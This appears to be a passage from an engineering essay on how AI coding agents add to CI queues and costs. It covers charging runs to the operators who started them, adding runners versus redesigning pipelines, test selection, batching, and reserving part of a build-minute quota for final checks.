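Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's CI service, has traditionally sold job slots by the month rather than charging by the minute. On 1 October it added GitHub's machines on pay-as-you-go terms, as van Wijk (2026) announced on Microsoft's Azure DevOps blog. If a team pays for slots, an agent's extra run lengthens the queue without adding to the bill, whereas if it pays by the minute and has no tight limit on simultaneous jobs, the run adds to the bill but delays nobody. Neither arrangement makes the operator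 bear the delay or the charge unless the company finds out whose run it was.

GitHub records which account started each run, but if an agent uses its operator's account, the record doesn't distinguish between them. To charge the right team, a company could give each agent its own account and have every run record the agent, its operator and the PR. It could then multiply each job's minutes by the machine's per-minute price and charge the result to the operator's budget. *GitHub Actions Is Becoming the Agent Runtime* similarly proposes required labels on agent PRs, default budgets and a named owner for each agent workflow.

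Agentic Workflows already measures AI use for each run. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* presents it as a benefit that spending on AI has moved from developers' own accounts to the organisation's budget, where managers can see it. However, developers who paid for their agents themselves had a reason to limit their use, and they lose that reason unless the organisation charges their teams.

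It is sometimes hard to decide who should be charged for a run. When a bad change fails in a merge queue, the changes behind it need new runs. Charging their authors would be unfair, so the cost should go to the change that failed. When a flaky test forces a rerun, the company could charge the team that owns the test, which would give that team a reason to fix it. This accounting is probably not worth the effort for a small company, which can learn most of what it needs from a monthly list of the ten workflows that used the most minutes.

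### More machines or a better design

A team with a long queue can rent more runners or change its pipeline so that it needs fewer. In *The Great CI Bottleneck of 2026*, Hykes (2026) argues for changing the pipeline. Hykes says that most pipelines run wasteful scripts on rented machines, which was affordable when people wrote all the code, and that larger machines will soon make no difference. Hykes also says that the case for faster machines is popular with the people who sell them, but Hykes's own company, Dagger, makes the kind of software the post recommends.

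Galbraith, whose company Depot sells faster CI, argues that larger machines help but are only one of many improvements. Part of the evidence comes from Linear, which moved less important jobs out of the checks that block a merge and loaded a saved copy of its database structure instead of replaying every past change. It then split its tests across more machines. This order makes sense because each additional machine repeats whatever preparation is left.

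Close, which makes sales software and has no CI product to sell, runs nearly 58,000 tests in about two and a half minutes, according to Rosenbaum (2026) in *Faster CI with Orchestrated Pytest Workers*. Its machines take tests from a shared queue, so one slow group of tests doesn't hold up the rest. Close also uses cheaper machines that the cloud company can take back at any moment, which is less disruptive because no machine has a fixed share of the tests.

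For a small team, buying an extra machine is usually the right first step. Running a two-core Linux machine all month costs about $259 at GitHub's rate. If a developer's time is worth a dollar a minute, the machine pays for itself once it saves the team a total of about four hours and twenty minutes of waiting a month. Two weeks of an engineer's time costs about $4,800 at that rate.

Whether that engineer's work pays off depends on how much there is to save. Bouzenia and Pradel studied 1.3 million workflow runs in 952 repositories and found that simple changes could cut runner time by up to 31%, and that many projects weren't using even well-known savings such as caching, according to a summary in *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (Onsori Delicheh, Cardoen and colleagues, 2026). At 31%, the two weeks' work would pay for itself in machine charges alone after about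 $15,500 of CI spending. A large company can spend that much in a week, but a five-person team may never reach it.

Reducing load or adding machines helps only briefly at the present rate of growth. If a team's load grows fourfold in a year, as it has for GitHub Actions as a whole, its runners will be as busy as before about three months after a 31% cut in load, or six months after the team doubles its number of machines.

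### Do limits just move the cost?

The main objection to all these measures is that they make CI figures look better by moving the burden elsewhere or letting untested code through. Whether that is true depends on the measure.

Testing in a sandbox shifts the burden to the operator, who chose to run the agent and benefits from the result. Requiring approval for every run shifts it the wrong way, because it saves inexpensive machine time by using a colleague's time. Batching shifts some of the burden to people whose changes work but who have to wait for a second run when another change in the batch fails. That is fair only if everyone's changes fail at about the same rate, so a team whose agents' changes fail more often should put those changes in separate batches.

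Test selection is the measure most likely to let a bug through. Suppose a team with ten runners makes 96 pushes in an eight-hour day. Each push starts a full pipeline of four ten-minute jobs, which keeps the runners busy 80% of the time. Each job waits about two minutes. Even if the waits for a push's four jobs overlap completely, the pushes spend a total of over three hours a day in the queue.

The team now adopts selection, which cuts each push to one job, and adds an hourly full run on the main branch to catch what selection misses. The runners are then busy only 27% of the time, and the queue almost disappears. If selection misses a bug in one change out of 200, and each missed bug delays ten colleagues by 20 minutes before someone finds it, the team loses about an hour and a half a day. Selection is still worthwhile, but by less than the drop in machine time suggests. With 60 pushes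 a day, the runners would have been half idle and the queue negligible before selection, so the team would lose more time to missed bugs than it saved by waiting less.

Hard quotas are the riskiest option. If a team requires a passing check before each merge and its build minutes run out, nobody can merge until the quota resets, including colleagues who used none of it. If someone lifts the requirement to get a release out, untested code gets merged. A team can avoid both problems by reserving part of the quota for final checks. With 2,000 minutes a month and a 40-minute pipeline, a reserve of 800 minutes covers 20 merges. An agent that has used up the other 1,200 minutes has to stop experimenting, but colleagues can still test and merge their work.
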